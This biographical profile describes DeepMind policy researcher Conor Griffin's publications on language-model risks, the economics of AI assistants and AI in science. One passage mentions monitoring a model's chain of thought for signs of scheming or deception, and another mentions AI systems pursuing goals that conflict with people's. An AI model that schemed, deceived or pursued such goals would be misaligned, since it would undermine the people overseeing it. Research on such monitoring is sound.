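# Conor Griffin, AI policy researcher at Google DeepMind

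## Career and role at Google DeepMind

Conor Griffin is an AI policy researcher at Google DeepMind, an AI laboratory founded in London in 2010 and bought by Google in 2014. Griffin studies how AI affects society and what governments and companies should do about it, and publishes reports and essays rather than new AI models. Topics include the harms that language models (AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to predict and produce text) may cause, AI assistants that act on a user's behalf and, most recently, AI in science. Griffin co-wrote nearly all of this work, and also writes for *AI Policy Perspectives*, a newsletter organised by members of DeepMind's policy team.

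Griffin, Wallace and colleagues addressed *A new golden age of discovery* (2024), an essay on AI in science, to "those who make and influence science policy, and funding decisions". *Science Needs AI Data Stocktakes* (Griffin, Wallace and Brown, 2026) is more specific and lists British government bodies that could lead projects to improve the data on nuclear fusion.

The UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA), which runs Britain's public fusion research and holds much of the data discussed in the 2026 essay, published an announcement of the essay. Google drew on the 2024 essay for its own recommendations to governments on AI and science. Both essays offer officials advice from colleagues of the scientists behind AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, who also work for a company that sells AI. Griffin and his co-authors acknowledged in 2024 that their essay "naturally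 reflects our vantage point as a private sector lab", though they believed their case was relevant to the whole of science.

### What a policy research team does

Jennifer Beroshi, then DeepMind's head of policy strategy and development, described the policy team's job in *Google DeepMind's vision* (2024), an Analysys Mason podcast interview with two consultants. She said the team drives the company's policy positions and builds "a good evidence base" for its advocacy, and research supplies that evidence.

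Google DeepMind advertised for an "AI Policy Researcher & Analyst", with applications due by 2 April 2024. The researcher's findings would inform the company's own decisions and its dealings with policymakers. The subjects ranged from public attitudes towards AI to the policy questions raised by its use in education, entertainment and science. Candidates had to be comfortable with technical literature and able to discuss it with specialists. The company preferred someone who liked moving between new and unexpected topics to someone attached to a single area of policy. The advertisement was for a new hire and did not describe Griffin's own post, but it fits Griffin's publications, which range from language models to fusion reactors over less than five years.

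Much of the work is interviewing. For the 2024 essay, Griffin and colleagues drew on more than two dozen interviews with scientists on DeepMind's own projects and with outsiders. For the 2026 essay, they interviewed 25 fusion experts, wrote a 20-page report, and then shortened it to an essay that a busy official might read to the end. They trained no models and ran no experiments. The skill is in working out which of a field's many complaints a funder could address, and the result depends heavily on whom they chose to interview.

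Technical safety researchers, by contrast, work on the AI system itself. Writing for the DeepMind Institute, an essay platform that researchers at Google and DeepMind started, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan argued for keeping a model's "chain of thought" open to inspection. This is the reasoning a model writes out while working towards an answer, and people can monitor it for signs of scheming or deception. A policy researcher would more likely ask whether a regulator should require developers to keep that reasoning readable, and who would check that they do. The result would be a recommendation to somebody with authority or a budget, rather than a better method of monitoring.

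Policy research is harder to distinguish from lobbying, which means asking officials for particular decisions on a company's behalf. Some DeepMind staff do work that is closer to lobbying, such as Owen Larter, the company's head of frontier policy and public affairs. An episode of the podcast *Scaling Laws* with Larter as the guest covers DeepMind's partnerships with national governments and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models (Frazier and Larter, 2026). Griffin's publications, by contrast, have named authors and sources that readers can check, and the 2026 essay lists points on which the experts disagreed.

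But Google does use the research in its advocacy. Griffin and four co-authors published their essay in November 2024, and it featured at an event called the AI for Science Forum. Google then wrote in its policy paper on science that its recommendations to governments "build on" the essay. So Griffin's daily work differs from a lobbyist's, but its purpose overlaps with lobbying. This doesn't make the essays wrong, but it is a reason to check their recommendations against sources with no stake in the sale of AI.

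DeepMind's organisation also suggests that its policy work mixes study with advocacy. Tom Lue, a DeepMind vice president, oversees the legal and public policy teams as well as the teams for frontier AI safety and governance, according to Stanford University's profile *Tom Lue*. He is a lawyer and was previously the company's general counsel. Others in policy also come from law and government. Séb Krier, who contributes to the newsletter, practised law at international firms and joined the British government's Office for Artificial Intelligence in 2018, according to MATS's *Sebastien Krier (Seb)*. His job at DeepMind is to combine research and strategy in shaping the company's policies on the governance of frontier AI.

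### The career on record

Griffin was publishing with DeepMind colleagues by December 2021, when a large group led by Laura Weidinger released a paper on the risks of language models. A long report on AI assistants and then an essay on science followed in 2024. Griffin gave an online talk about the essay, and BuzzRobot's announcement, *Seizing the AI Opportunity for Science by Google DeepMind*, describes the speaker as someone "who works on AI policy research".

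The newest description of the role, in Reletter's early June 2026 directory entry for the newsletter *AI Policy Perspectives*, is almost identical: "AI policy research at Google DeepMind". It doesn't give a job title or indicate rank. Neither the talk announcement nor the directory entry gives Griffin's education, earlier jobs or date of joining DeepMind. The December 2021 paper therefore shows only that Griffin was working with the laboratory by then, and that work may have begun well before.

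Any statement about Griffin's "present" role is also best dated to June 2026, because DeepMind changed considerably that summer. On 5 August, Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported a major restructuring after model delays and a run of prominent departures. Later that month, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs* (2026) reported that Google was about to move an AI responsibility team of roughly 90 people from DeepMind to its global affairs organisation.

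That second change matters for the boundary between research and lobbying because global affairs handles lobbying and public policy for all of Google. DIGITIMES reported worries among staff that the team would lose independence and become less able to spot risks in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* raises the further worry that the team would lose access. These fears were voiced before the move happened. Griffin's author line predates the reorganisation, so it doesn't show whether Griffin's post moved too. If it did, the work would sit closer to the company's lobbyists than it did when Griffin and colleagues wrote the essays.

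### AI Policy Perspectives

The newsletter dates from about 2023. By early June 2026, Reletter counted 88 issues, all free to read. That averages about one every twelve days, though Reletter lists the newsletter as weekly, which was roughly true that spring.

Reletter lists seven people as the newsletter's authors, along with an account in the newsletter's own name, though BuzzRobot's announcement calls it "Conor's" newsletter. Five mention DeepMind in their author lines: Griffin, Krier, Don Wallace, Julian Jacobs (also a doctoral student at Oxford), and Tom Rachman (whose job is to write about AI policy). The other two are Julia Haas and Theo Brown, who co-wrote the fusion essay with Griffin.

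The newsletter covers a wide range of subjects. In the weeks before the directory entry, it ran articles on AI and the football World Cup, criminals' use of AI, and language models and morality. The essay on fusion data had appeared there a little earlier. In a regular monthly series, the newsletter's writers pick four recent papers on AI safety and responsibility that they have seen people discussing. The fifth edition, from around the end of May 2026, included a project to test AI agents on "messy" real-world tasks and a risk assessment of one of the Kimi models from the Chinese company Moonshot. The series is a reasonable place to start for a reader who wants to know what DeepMind's policy staff are paying attention to.

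All contributors write "in a personal capacity", which ordinarily means that they speak for themselves and not for Google or DeepMind. Griffin and co-authors similarly wrote in the 2024 essay that all views and any mistakes "belong solely to the authors".

The phrase probably doesn't imply much distance from the employer. DeepMind allowed the fusion essay to run in the newsletter and also published it on its own website. In the 2024 essay, Griffin and colleagues write of "our AlphaFold 2 system" and "our CEO Demis Hassabis", and they thank Beroshi, Lue and Krier, among others, for interviews or comments on the draft. Outsiders have ignored the distinction. UKAEA announced the fusion essay as "Google DeepMind's new essay", and BuzzRobot credited the earlier one to the company in much the same words.

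Articles from the DeepMind Institute also carry a notice that they are not Google's official view, including one by Hassabis, who co-founded the laboratory. Since even a founder's article carries such a notice, its presence on a policy researcher's essay is weak evidence of independence. The notice does let authors try out ideas that the company has not adopted, and it leaves the company free to drop them. It is sensible to attribute the essay's argument to the people who signed it, while keeping their employer in mind.

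### Co-authors and main publications

Griffin seldom publishes alone. Griffin contributed to the 2021 paper on language models whose first author was Laura Weidinger, who studies the ethics and risks of AI.

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, led the 2024 report on assistants and also worked on the 2021 paper. According to a *Guardian* profile excerpted in the Center for Genetics and Society's *‘There’s this deep mystery of what, actually, is this thing?’*, Gabriel taught political theory at Oxford and did crisis work for the United Nations Development Programme in Sudan and Lebanon. Ethicists therefore led the teams that produced Griffin's two publications on risk.

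On the science essays, Griffin is first author and has different co-authors. Don Wallace, who works on policy development and strategy at DeepMind, is second author of both. Juan Mateos-Garcia, a researcher on innovation, and Pushmeet Kohli, a computer scientist who led DeepMind's research on AI for science, co-wrote the 2024 essay but not the one on fusion. Kohli was therefore recommending more AI in science while also building it.

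The main publications, in order of date:

- December 2021: *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, by Weidinger, Griffin and many others, a risk taxonomy, or ordered classification of the harms a technology may cause.
- April 2024: *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, by Gabriel and a large group that included Griffin, on AI agents that plan and act for a user.
- November 2024: *A new golden age of discovery*, by Griffin, Wallace, Mateos-Garcia, Hanna Schieve and Kohli, on AI as an instrument of scientific research.
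- April 2026: *Science Needs AI Data Stocktakes*, by Griffin, Wallace and Brown, a proposal for interview-based surveys of the data that scientific fields lack, with fusion as the trial case.

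## Risks of language models and AI assistants

Griffin's earliest known work at DeepMind is *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), which sorts 21 harms that language models may cause into six areas. The team worked on it from autumn 2020 to the following summer. Most chatbots and voice assistants did not yet run on language models, so much of the paper is about harms the team expected in the future.

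Other researchers had already written about particular dangers, such as biased text and leaked personal data. The overview covered the risks together because fixing one harm in isolation can make another worse. Some methods of reducing toxic language, for example, had also biased models against marginalised groups. DeepMind called the overview "an essential step" towards understanding the risks and reducing harm. Weidinger and colleagues wanted it to inform decisions inside AI laboratories as well as public debate. They put much of the responsibility on the laboratories, because few outsiders had enough access to the models to test them.

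Griffin is the fourth of the paper's 23 authors. The order of the names doesn't show who wrote what, so the views in the paper are the group's.

| Risk area | How the harm comes about | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | The model reproduces unjust or abusive language from its training data | Stereotypes and unfair discrimination; exclusionary norms; toxic language; worse performance for some social groups |
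| Information hazards | The model's output contains private or dangerous information | Leaking private information; correctly inferring private information; leaking or inferring other sensitive information |
| Misinformation harms | The model gives a high probability to false or poor information | Misleading users; material harm, for example from bad medical advice; leading users to act unethically or illegally |
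| Malicious uses | People use the model to do harm | Cheaper disinformation; fraud and scams; code for cyber attacks or weapons; surveillance and censorship |
| Human-computer interaction harms | People talk to the system and misjudge it | Overreliance on humanlike systems; exploiting trust to obtain private information; stereotypes implied by an assistant's apparent gender or ethnicity |
| Automation, access and environmental harms | Widely used applications benefit some groups more than others | Environmental costs; inequality and worse jobs; damage to creative industries; unequal access |

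The paper labels each risk "observed" or "anticipated" and illustrates most of them with an invented exchange. In one, an anxious user asks for help and the model claims to be a fully qualified therapist. The sixth area has no exchanges, since a conversation with a chatbot can't easily show job losses or rising carbon emissions.

### From a risk to a remedy

Weidinger and colleagues then traced each kind of harm to its source. Toxic language and private data come from the training text. False statements result from training itself, because a language model learns how likely a sentence is, and a likely sentence can be untrue. Energy use depends on the size of the model and how many people use it. Fraud comes from people who use the model with the intent to commit it.

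A risk's origin suggests where to look for a remedy, but there is often more than one. If a model repeats somebody's phone number, for example, its developers could have removed such data before training. They could also have used differential privacy, a mathematical technique that limits how much anyone can learn about one individual from a dataset, or restricted who may use the model and for what. The paper recommended pursuing several remedies in parallel, and noted that a later fix is sometimes easier than one at the source.

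Griffin and his co-authors listed the economic harm of "increasing inequality and negative effects on job quality" in their sixth area of risk and classed it as anticipated. The harm begins when companies use language models for paid work, such as answering customers, translating documents or writing code. Griffin and his co-authors thought the risk of widespread unemployment was relatively low in the short to medium term. They cited US government projections of fewer customer service jobs by 2029 but more jobs for translators, despite better translation software.

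They worried more about the mix of new jobs, which might include a few well-paid "frontier" jobs developing the technology and many poorly paid "last-mile" jobs, such as checking a model's output for errors. Work could also get worse for people who kept their jobs. Warehouse robots had taken over some dangerous and dull tasks, but some workers then faced a faster pace, tighter control and less contact with other people.

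Part of this risk comes from the model's design. Developers choose which languages it handles well and who can afford access to it, and so influence who can build useful products with it. In *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models*, the conference version of the paper, Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues (2022) suggested addressing the risk through training in new skills, more inclusive design of applications and monitoring of the economic effects. These remedies are much vaguer than deleting a phone number from a dataset. Whether a customer service worker ends up supervising software for less money depends on the employer, the worker's bargaining power and demand for the service, none of which the model's developer controls.

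The passage on jobs is also the part Griffin is most likely to have worked on. The distinction between frontier and last-mile jobs and the study of warehouse robots both reappear in a 2024 chapter with Griffin as first author. But Iason Gabriel is also an author of both texts, so the overlap doesn't prove who wrote the earlier passage.

### What changed in 2022

The conference version has the same 23 authors in a slightly different order, with Griffin still fourth. It calls the taxonomy "comprehensive" instead of "initial", as in 2021, and explains how it was developed. The researchers held workshops at DeepMind to identify risks, including some that had not yet appeared, and then searched the literature for any they had missed.

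The biggest change in the revised taxonomy was to separate observed risks from anticipated ones. It gave evidence and possible remedies for each observed risk and covered the anticipated risks more briefly. It also merged some risks and split another, so the headings now list 20, although the abstract still gives 21. Half of the 20 are anticipated. Unequal access to the technology, classed as observed in 2021, moved to the anticipated group, which left environmental damage as the only observed risk in the sixth area. Judged by these labels, the economic part of the taxonomy was its most speculative.

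Weidinger and colleagues covered risks from operating language models and mostly left out those from training them, such as the working conditions of people who label data. They also left out risks specific to particular applications, except general chatbots. They referred readers elsewhere for superintelligence and other long-term concerns.

### The AI Risk Repository

The taxonomy soon faced a demanding test in a public database of AI risks, which Slattery, Saeri and colleagues began in 2024 and describe in *The AI Risk Repository* (2026). Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland maintain it. They wanted to organize a field in which one list of risks might use "privacy" to mean a leak of training data and another might use it to mean freedom from government surveillance.

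Their search produced 17,288 records. They used software that ranks records by likely relevance to help screen 7,945 of these, then read 91 documents in full and kept 43. By December 2025 they had added another 31 that experts recommended. The March 2026 version covers these 74 documents, from which the team extracted 1,725 risks.

Slattery and colleagues sorted the risks by type of harm using best-fit framework synthesis. In this method, researchers try to fit a batch of items into an existing taxonomy, change the categories where items don't fit, and repeat this until the categories stop changing. The team started from the 2022 taxonomy because it and its related papers were among the most cited, covered many of the usual categories and had already gone through several versions. They also borrowed definitions from the 2021 paper and from *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI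 Systems* (2023), which Weidinger also led and Griffin co-wrote.

They sorted 100 risks, then another 100, and then the 577 that remained in the database at that stage. Three kinds of risk most often had no place to go:

- failures and limitations of the AI system itself, including systems that pursue goals in conflict with those of people
- attacks on the security of AI systems
- competition between developers, and other failures to govern the technology

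The finished version has seven domains and 24 subdomains. The team added security to the privacy domain, added competition and governance to the socioeconomic harms, and made system safety a new seventh domain. The team could place 87% of the 1,725 risks in this scheme. Most of the others lacked detail or didn't meet the team's definition of a risk.

Six of the seven domains clearly derive from the 2022 areas. This shows that the categories DeepMind's researchers chose are usable, but not that they are better than the alternatives, because the method favours the framework it starts with and changes it only where risks don't fit. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the starting framework acts as a "lens". A single reviewer sorted each risk, and nobody outside the team has formally tested whether other people would sort them the same way. The database also doesn't rank risks by likelihood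 or severity.

The 2022 taxonomy omits the safety and failures of AI systems, a domain that over 75% of the documents in the database discuss. It openly excludes long-term safety and points to the literature on it. The models of 2021 mostly produced text on request, and the narrow scope made it possible to support half of the listed risks with evidence from real systems. Few lists are complete, and the average framework in the database covers only eight of the 24 subdomains. The omission was defensible at the time, but a company that used the taxonomy today as a checklist for an AI agent would overlook the possibility that the agent pursues the wrong goal.

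The paper's omission of competition is harder to excuse. The pressure to release a model before a rival does already exists and doesn't depend on future capabilities. It arguably falls outside a paper about operating models, because it affects how companies develop them. Still, the staff of a leading laboratory were unusually well placed to describe it.

### Griffin's chapter on the economy

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) shifts the focus from language models to AI assistants. Its chapters have their own bylines, and Griffin is listed first on chapter 17, "Economic Impact", followed by Juan Mateos-Garcia, Séb Krier, Geoff Keeling, Alexander Reese and Gabriel. The chapter is better evidence of Griffin's views on AI and work than the 2021 paper, though it still presents views shared with co-authors.

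The 2021 paper deliberately left out the benefits of language models. In later work on AI assistants, Griffin and co-authors considered both benefits and risks, and divided the economic effects into employment, job quality, productivity growth and inequality.

Griffin and the co-authors began with forecasts of AI's effect on employment. Researchers typically break a job into tasks and estimate how many of them AI could do. Using this method, Frey and Osborne (2013) judged that 47% of jobs were at risk of automation, and early studies mostly identified drivers, factory workers and others in routine physical work as vulnerable. After large language models arrived, Eloundou and colleagues (2023) found that educated workers such as translators and tax advisers were more exposed. But AI could either replace an exposed worker or make the worker more valuable, so Griffin and the co-authors then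 looked at what had happened in practice.

The studies cited in the chapter found little sign of mass job losses. Handel (2022) and Albanesi and colleagues (2023) saw no clear acceleration of losses in exposed occupations in American and European data. Acemoglu and colleagues (2022) did find a small reduction in hiring. Milanez (2023) studied almost 100 finance and manufacturing organisations that had adopted AI, and almost 80% reported no change in the number of jobs. Employers that cut jobs did so mainly by not replacing people who left. The chapter concludes that AI had not yet done major damage to employment, perhaps because most applications weren't very powerful and such effects take time.

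The evidence on job quality was mixed. Some workers told Milanez that AI had made their work safer and more rewarding, while others reported less privacy and more stress. Acemoglu and Johnson (2023) warned that employers could use AI to watch staff more closely and make them work harder without paying them much more.

The chapter's best experiments are on productivity. Peng and colleagues (2023) asked software developers to build a web server, and those with GitHub Copilot, an AI programming tool, finished almost 60% faster. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2023) gave an AI assistant to more than 5,000 customer service agents, who then resolved 14% more issues per hour on average. In both studies, the less experienced or less skilled workers gained most. Jia and colleagues (2023) found the opposite in telephone sales, where the top performers used the AI's help more creatively.

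Griffin and the co-authors doubted that such gains would automatically reach the whole economy. If AI helps everyone be creative in similar ways, the total stock of new ideas may grow less than individual results suggest. Savings in one sector may also go into others, such as health and education, that don't become more productive, which is known as the Baumol effect. Goldman Sachs had estimated that generative AI could add 1.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth for ten years after mass adoption, but official statistics at the time showed little sign of such an increase.

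These findings have mixed implications for inequality. A tool that helps novices could narrow pay gaps, but only if novices can bargain for higher wages. Meanwhile, the best new jobs appear near AI companies, mostly in cities in rich countries. Lee and Clarke (2019) estimated that ten new high-tech jobs in Britain created seven service jobs, six of them low-skilled, and that low-skilled workers were worse off once housing costs were counted. The last-mile jobs described in the 2021 paper are here called "data enrichment", which means preparing data for AI models and may employ millions of people. Griffin and co-authors thought that better conditions in this work could reduce inequality between countries, but that they were no substitute for AI development in poorer countries.

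The experiments tested tools that suggest text or code to a person, but the report defines an assistant as something that acts on the person's behalf. The authors knew of no substantial research on the aggregate effects of such assistants, so they reasoned from two cases, teaching and programming.

They did not expect AI to replace teachers. Schools have struggled to make technology work without teachers' involvement, the world faced an estimated shortage of 69 million teachers by 2030, and children go to school for more than knowledge. Fully virtual schools in the United States had also produced poor results. Private tutors looked more vulnerable because many AI products imitate what tutors do.

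The authors cited GitHub's figure that Copilot was writing 30% of new code. Even if that share rose to 80% or 90%, which they called "another big if", they expected demand for human programmers to remain strong. They argued that the economy would need more software and that programmers are used to retraining. They also argued that people would still have to make sure code was secure, legal and understandable, and that new programming languages would appear faster than the data to train AI on them.

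That "if" looks much less doubtful in late 2026 than it did in early 2024, so the argument now depends on the four reasons. The first two concern the economy and the workforce, and could hold however good AI becomes. The last two now look weaker because they rest on limits of the technology, and they lose much of their force if an agent can check its own code for security flaws or learn a new programming language from its documentation. The chapter's optimism about programmers is therefore less secure than its caution about productivity.

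### Recommendations without an owner

Griffin and the co-authors first recommended better monitoring. Governments could fund studies of neglected subjects such as job quality, and combine data on occupations, start-up funding and cloud computing to see where companies use assistants. Chapter 19 of the report, on evaluation, doesn't name Griffin but gives a reason for such monitoring. It separates tests of a model's capabilities from studies of how people interact with the model and studies of its effects on society. Economic harm may show up only in the studies of society, so a laboratory can't rule it out by testing a model before release.

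The second recommendation was to encourage useful assistants, such as those for scientists, teachers and job seekers, through public research funding and careful adoption in public services. Griffin and his co-authors took seriously the argument that AI designed to replace workers could lock society into fewer and worse jobs. But they also feared that governments would protect obsolete jobs and stifle innovation if they tried to steer the technology too firmly.

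Their remaining proposals were training, consultation with employees before new technology arrives, and a stronger social safety net. These are all sensible, and most would be even without AI. The chapter doesn't rank the measures, estimate their costs or assign them to particular public bodies, so it is much less useful to an official than the later essay on fusion data. It also leaves out AI's effect on competition between companies, "for reasons of scope". The omission is significant in a chapter by employees of a company that sells AI assistants, because the number of sellers affects what users pay and who keeps the gains.

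## The case for using AI in science

*A new golden age of discovery*, an essay Griffin and colleagues published in November 2024, argues that science has become slow and laborious and that AI can help. They pointed out that the American scientific workforce had grown more than sevenfold in half a century, while productivity growth had slowed in much of the world. Breakthroughs seemed to need ever more researchers. They blamed scale and complexity, since scientists must master a growing literature, run more complicated experiments and choose among more possible answers than anyone could test. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks to find patterns in data, is good at such problems. They therefore urged governments to speed up its use in science and steer it towards the areas where it would have most impact.

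Protein structures are their best example. Working out a single structure by x-ray crystallography can take years and cost about $100,000, while the AlphaFold database offers 200 million predicted structures for free.

It is harder to show that scale and complexity are what hold back science as a whole. In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan argue that scientists publish far more than they used to without a matching rise in progress, because academic careers reward the number of papers. They call this the "production-progress paradox". AI makes papers easier to produce, so it could widen the gap. Griffin and the co-authors also mention the pressure to "publish or perish", but as a threat to creativity, not as a rival explanation of the slowdown. The difference matters for policy because a good model removes the constraint if the problem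 is slow experiments, but may just help everyone publish more if the problem is incentives.

### Five opportunities

The authors chose five uses of AI that they considered imperative, each aimed at a particular obstacle.

| Opportunity | Obstacle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Too much literature to read | Google's Gemini model found and extracted data from the relevant part of 200,000 papers within a day |
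| Data | Little usable data on much of the natural and social world | A model predicted what poorly described proteins do, which added entries to public databases |
| Experiments | Slow, expensive or inaccessible facilities | An AI agent learned to control the shape of the plasma in a simulated fusion reactor |
| Models | Systems too complex for equations to capture fully | A weather model beat traditional forecasts up to ten days ahead on accuracy and speed |
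| Solutions | Too many candidates to try | Two systems solved four of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad |

The last row is easiest to understand with numbers. A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 standard kinds. A chain of 400 amino acids therefore has 20^400 possible sequences, or roughly 10^520. A computer checking a billion sequences every second since the Big Bang would have checked about 10^26 of them.

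But the problem is easier than the size of the space suggests. A drug designer needs only one protein that works well enough, and similar sequences often behave alike. A model can learn these patterns from known proteins and focus on promising candidates, but only if somebody has already collected good data on the known proteins.

AlphaMissense, a DeepMind model for genetics, shows how AI can guide experiments without replacing them. A missense variant is a single-letter change in DNA that swaps one amino acid in a protein for another. The average person has more than 9,000 of them, mostly harmless. Human experts had confirmed the effects of only about 0.1% of the 71 million possible variants. AlphaMissense labelled 89% of them, 57% as likely benign and 32% as likely harmful, and left the other 11% as uncertain. These labels are predictions and can be wrong, so researchers still have to test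 the important variants in the laboratory, but they have a much better idea of where to begin.

### Nine ingredients

Griffin and colleagues developed an "AI for Science production function" from more than two dozen interviews. Economists use a production function to calculate output from inputs such as labour and capital. Griffin and colleagues describe theirs as a toy model, and in practice it is a checklist without quantities. It covers problem selection, evaluation, computing power, data, organisational design, interdisciplinary work, adoption, partnerships, and safety and responsibility.

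DeepMind looks for "root node" problems, whose solutions would open up new branches of research. A suitable problem also has a huge number of possible solutions, plenty of data and a clear measure of success. Timing matters too. The fusion project relied on a learning algorithm that had just been released and a fast new simulator that made up for a shortage of data. The problem must also be easy enough to yield intermediate results, or the team can't tell whether it is making progress.

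Evaluation shows whether a model is really improving. DeepMind's weather forecasters began with a few variables, such as surface temperature, and later used more than 1,300 measures. They had learned that a model can score well by making vague predictions, because standard measures penalise it more for predicting a storm slightly in the wrong place than for predicting rain over a wide area. So the team also checked whether the forecasts were useful for tasks such as tracking cyclones. Protein researchers have had an independent test since 1994, a competition held every two years in which they predict structures that experimenters have found but not yet released.

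Good data sometimes comes from a government plan, such as the Materials Project, which the Obama administration launched and DeepMind later used to predict 2.2 million new crystals. Good data can also come from a few enthusiasts, such as the small team behind gnomAD, a collection of genetic variants that AlphaMissense drew on. AlphaFold benefited from the Protein Data Bank, whose quality was high because journals made authors deposit their structures and professional curators set the standards.

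The advice is sensible and unusually concrete, but the evidence for it comes largely from projects that worked. Failed projects may also have had good data and a clear measure of success, so without a comparable set of failures, nobody can tell which of the nine ingredients led to success.

### Five risks and the authors' replies

Griffin and his co-authors expected AI to benefit science on balance in all five areas where critics most often see a risk. They thought this would be hardest to achieve for creativity and equity.

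**Creativity.** If thousands of scientists consult similar language models, they may get similar ideas, or they may crowd into the problems that suit AI. Griffin and his co-authors replied that funders should keep supporting exploratory research and research without AI, and that scientists could tune models to their own interests. They added that AI can find ideas that people miss, such as "move 37", with which DeepMind's AlphaGo surprised experts at the board game Go.

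Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, tested the worry that AI narrows research. They studied 41.3 million papers published in six natural sciences between 1980 and 2025 (the study has since been updated). They used a language model to identify papers that used AI, and human experts checked a sample. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as other scientists and received 4.84 times as many citations. To measure breadth, the team mapped the papers so that similar ones were close together. Batches of AI papers had a 4.63% smaller spread than batches of other papers. There was also 22% less engagement among papers that built on the same AI paper than among papers that built on the same non-AI paper.

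The narrowing is real but modest, and AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, so they can't yet have narrowed science as a whole by much. Hao and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not fully establish cause and effect.

*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) was more encouraging. It compared over a million papers on novelty and citations, and found that AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to reach the top tenth for creativity. Scientists who applied existing AI tools did best at combining existing knowledge in new ways, while those who adapted a model to their own problem did relatively better at introducing new concepts. Part of the advantage may reflect popularity, because citations count towards the creativity score and AI papers attract about twice as many per year as other papers.

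Both results can be true, because a paper may be more original than average even if its authors work in the same area as everyone else. Hao and colleagues found that the availability of data largely explained where AI research clustered, while funding priorities and a topic's existing popularity hardly mattered. This is awkward for DeepMind, which favours problems with plenty of data. But it strengthens the essay's proposal to collect data in neglected fields, which is a better answer to the narrowing than anything in the essay's section on creativity.

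Language models invent facts and citations, and they could flood journals with poor papers. In their essay, Griffin and his co-authors pointed to checklists of good practice and to models that tie their statements to sources. They also hoped that AI would help to detect fraudulent images and review large bodies of evidence. These uses are plausible, but researchers also make mistakes with AI that fraud detectors would not catch. A common one is leakage, in which data used to test a model also appears in its training data and makes the model look better than it is. Kapoor and Narayanan have catalogued hundreds of papers with errors in their use of AI. The training courses proposed in the essay would cover leakage, so they could improve reliability more than the tools it lists.

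If AI users do publish three times as much because of AI, they also add to the reading burden that the authors want AI to relieve.

**Understanding.** An AI model may predict how a protein folds without helping anyone understand why. In a survey by *Nature*, scientists named this as the biggest risk of AI in science. The authors replied that models build on existing theory, and that researchers can sometimes extract new ideas from them. For example, DeepMind researchers had extracted unfamiliar chess concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to human experts. Predictions can also open up new research. One group used AlphaFold's structures to discover an ancient member of a protein family that may help scientists edit RNA. The discovery challenged earlier assumptions about how the family evolved.

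Eight months earlier, Messeri and Crockett (2024) had raised a different problem in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*. They argued that scientists who trust AI may believe they understand more than they do. These scientists may also think they have explored every hypothesis when they have explored only those that AI can test, or treat a model as neutral when it reflects the viewpoints of its developers and those in its training data. Messeri and Crockett think more capable models won't fix this, and more convincing ones could make it worse.

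The essay's reply doesn't really address this objection. A technique that produces a neat explanation of a model's output could make scientists more confident without improving their understanding. The chess study is the essay's best answer, because its success depended on people learning something. On the other hand, Messeri and Crockett's paper is conceptual and draws on published proposals for AI and psychology research. They did not measure what scientists understand with and without AI, so their paper is a good reason to run that experiment but not evidence of how it would turn out.

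**Equity.** Women make up only 33% of scientists, and genetic studies rely heavily on people of European ancestry. The AI workforce is even less representative, and models can reproduce the biases in their data. The authors hoped that free or cheap databases would let more scientists study neglected problems, and cited AlphaFold's 2 million users in over 190 countries. That figure indicates wide access, but it doesn't measure who chooses the research questions or whose diseases receive attention. The authors also wrote that AI could not replace long-term investment in education and laboratories where they are most lacking.

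**Environment.** Griffin and his co-authors cited a 2021 estimate that large data centres produced 0.1–0.2% of global emissions. They expected AI's direct emissions to matter much less than its indirect effects, such as better batteries and more efficient electricity grids. According to DeepMind's internal analysis, fully training AlphaFold 2 used roughly as much energy as finding the structures of fewer than ten proteins by experiment. This is the least convincing of the five replies, because the estimate predates the boom in language models, the internal analysis covers one small and very successful model, and the largest benefits had not happened yet.

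### A discredited study

In May 2025, Griffin and his co-authors removed from their essay a reference to a study of AI in materials science that had turned out to be untrustworthy. In a note at the end of the essay, they admitted that they had missed the warning signs and called the episode a reminder to be "appropriately skeptical with big claims".

Little of Griffin and colleagues' case rested on the study. They linked to it three times in the original version but described its findings in only one sentence, reporting that experienced materials scientists had been critical to judging which of an AI model's suggestions were viable. They used this finding to show why AI laboratories need outside partners, which DeepMind's work with biologists at the Francis Crick Institute also shows. The other two links supported passing remarks about new materials.

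However, the episode draws attention to a gap in the essay, which gives many examples of what AI models can do but no controlled comparison of how much scientists discover with and without them. Such a comparison would be the most direct test of the essay's main claim.

### Can AI invent a theory?

Griffin and colleagues distinguished three kinds of creativity in AI. Interpolation finds new ideas within the training data, extrapolation goes beyond the data, and invention produces an entirely new theory, as Einstein did with general relativity. They wrote that AI did not yet show invention, and that it still struggled with the deeper reasoning of human scientists.

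The remark about reasoning is out of date, at least in mathematics. The 2024 examples included problems from a school competition, but by late 2026 AI had solved research problems that had been open for decades.

It is less clear whether AI can invent theories. Mathematicians had already posed these problems, while a new theory often begins with a question nobody has thought to ask. But a hard proof can itself require new concepts, so the line between extrapolation and invention is not sharp. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof. Progress is likely to be slower in fields where each test takes months in a laboratory or involves human volunteers, as the authors expected.

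In *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, Kohli (2026) still called AI "a tool in the hands of scientists", but looked ahead to AI agents that generate their own hypotheses.

### Four proposals, and what governments did

The essay ends with four proposals for governments and funders:

- Invite scientists to name the most important problems that suit AI, and set up a global fund to work on them. The model is David Hilbert's list of 23 unsolved mathematical problems from 1900.
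- Create an international network of "data observatories" to survey what data each field has and lacks. Griffin later developed this idea in the essay on fusion.
- Teach AI as a scientific instrument, with introductory courses open to every postgraduate science student.
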